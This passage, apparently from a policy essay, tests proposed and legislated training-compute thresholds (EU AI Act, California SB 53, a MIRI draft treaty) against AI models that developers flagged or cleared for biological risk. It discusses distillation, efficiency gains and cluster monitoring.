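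The best reply is that the usual count leaves out compute spent on other models. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, meaning that it trained o3 on the larger model's output. In an early example of distillation, researchers trained a copy that kept 97% of a model's abilities with 3% of the compute. If small models get their biological skill from large ones, dangerous ability may first require a very large training run, even though a small run can copy it afterwards. Compute would then still play a causal role, but the compute used to train the copy would be a bad guide to its danger.

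The fourth premise, that more compute brings more ability, is therefore true only when the developer holds methods and data roughly constant. The models of 2025 did not meet this condition, because reasoning training spread through the industry between the first cleared model and the last flagged one.

Compute could still serve as a first filter. A first filter needs to stop nearly every dangerous model, but it can also stop many harmless ones, because those only go on to further testing. Developers can calculate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, and a company can't lower the figure by testing carelessly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do. They use compute, which they call an "available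 proxy", because nobody can confidently predict those abilities in advance. Epoch AI also considers training compute a useful proxy for capability.

### The lines in law and in proposals

Lawmakers and campaigners have already chosen several training-compute thresholds. Applying each one to the fifteen models shows how well it would have separated the two groups, although none was intended to mark the point at which biological danger begins. The costs assume $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation.

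| Line | Cost of a run that reaches it | Flagged models above | Flagged models below | Cleared models above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's draft agreement) | $1.4 million | All four | None | Probably all eleven |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | $14 million | Probably all four | Probably none | Nine |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's SB 53) | $140 million | Claude Opus 4, on its central estimate | GPT-5 and probably ChatGPT agent; Deep Think unknown | GPT-4.5, on its hardware estimate |

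The EU AI Act uses a threshold of **10^25 FLOP** of training compute to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risks", though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The threshold probably covers all the flagged models, but the evidence for ChatGPT agent and Deep Think is only that they derive from models trained with about that much compute or more.

Nine of the eleven cleared models are also above the line: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, o1, deep research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of these placements are probable rather than certain, and deep research counts only because OpenAI built it on an early version of o3. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models of any kind above the line and another 22 that it could not confidently place below it. The 33 include the video generators Sora and Veo, which have no obvious use in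 making a pathogen.

The two cleared models below the line are a reason for caution, because they took little compute to train but were among the more capable cleared models. o4-mini has a higher capability index than Claude Opus 4, and gpt-oss-120b came close to o3 on several biological tests after further training. The problem had grown by 2026, when Reflection AI's Beam matched gpt-5-thinking on biology questions with training compute that could fall on either side of the line.

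Models built from earlier models also raise a legal difficulty. According to Epoch AI, discussions of the law suggested that the EU would not treat a fine-tuned version as a separate model unless fine-tuning significantly changed the level of risk. Google DeepMind had to test Deep Think to establish whether its biological risk had changed, so a regulator would need those results before deciding whether the model required separate scrutiny.

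California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold would have been too high to filter for biological risk in 2025. On central estimates, Opus 4 is above it, and so is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI cleared, if the hardware estimate is right. But GPT-5 and probably ChatGPT agent, the only models that OpenAI flagged that summer, are below it.

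The compute threshold covers Grok 3 and Grok 4, which have no biological-risk determination. This is an advantage over a system that relies on companies' own findings, because a model's training compute doesn't depend on whether the company makes a finding. An outside regulator could use the threshold to require tests that the company had not published.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as developers spend more on training. In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its scenarios for 2030 range from 61 models if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. A regulator who wanted to examine only the few largest models would have to keep raising the threshold.

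Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose the strictest of the three limits. Under their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, governments would ban training runs above **10^24 FLOP** and supervise those above 10^22 FLOP. The agreement is mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, with biological weapons as a lesser concern.

They set the ban's level cautiously because, they argue, nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They expected models trained with 2025 methods on less than 10^24 FLOP to be safe, and wanted a margin for better methods later. That figure is a little below the compute of strong open models of the time. They put DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10^24, which is within the range calculated from OpenAI's chip-hours.

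Every model in the table with an estimate is above this line, and o4-mini probably is too. Every flagged model is therefore above the line, but the line can't distinguish flagged models from cleared ones. Its supporters would not consider this a failure, because they want to stop the whole group. However, governments would then also ban models that nobody has found dangerous.

The draft has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models, which bears more directly on the biological cases. At the prices used above, that much compute costs about $140,000. The attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss-120b had at least a million dollars, enough to buy about seven times as much. The limit would have blocked ChatGPT agent and Deep Think if the further training for each used more than 1% of the compute needed to train a 10^25 FLOP base model. Enforcing this limit would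 be harder than enforcing the main ban, since a run of that size needs far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At full 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

Other proposals set widely different limits on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which would ban training above a specified cap. One sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The two with the highest cap would regulate but not ban runs from 10^25 FLOP up to the cap. No model in the table comes near 10^27 FLOP. An Epoch AI researcher quoted in Transformer estimated that a run of that size would take at least 200,000 chips. The thousandfold range partly reflects the proposals' different aims, but it also shows little agreement about where danger begins.

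Regulators have reason to raise a fixed compute threshold as training budgets grow and to lower it as training methods improve. If efficiency improves threefold a year, matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today will take about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into training methods as well as the size of training runs. They calculate that without the restriction on research, inspectors would each year have to monitor clusters a third as large as the year before to keep the same control over what developers could build, and would eventually have to monitor consumer computers.
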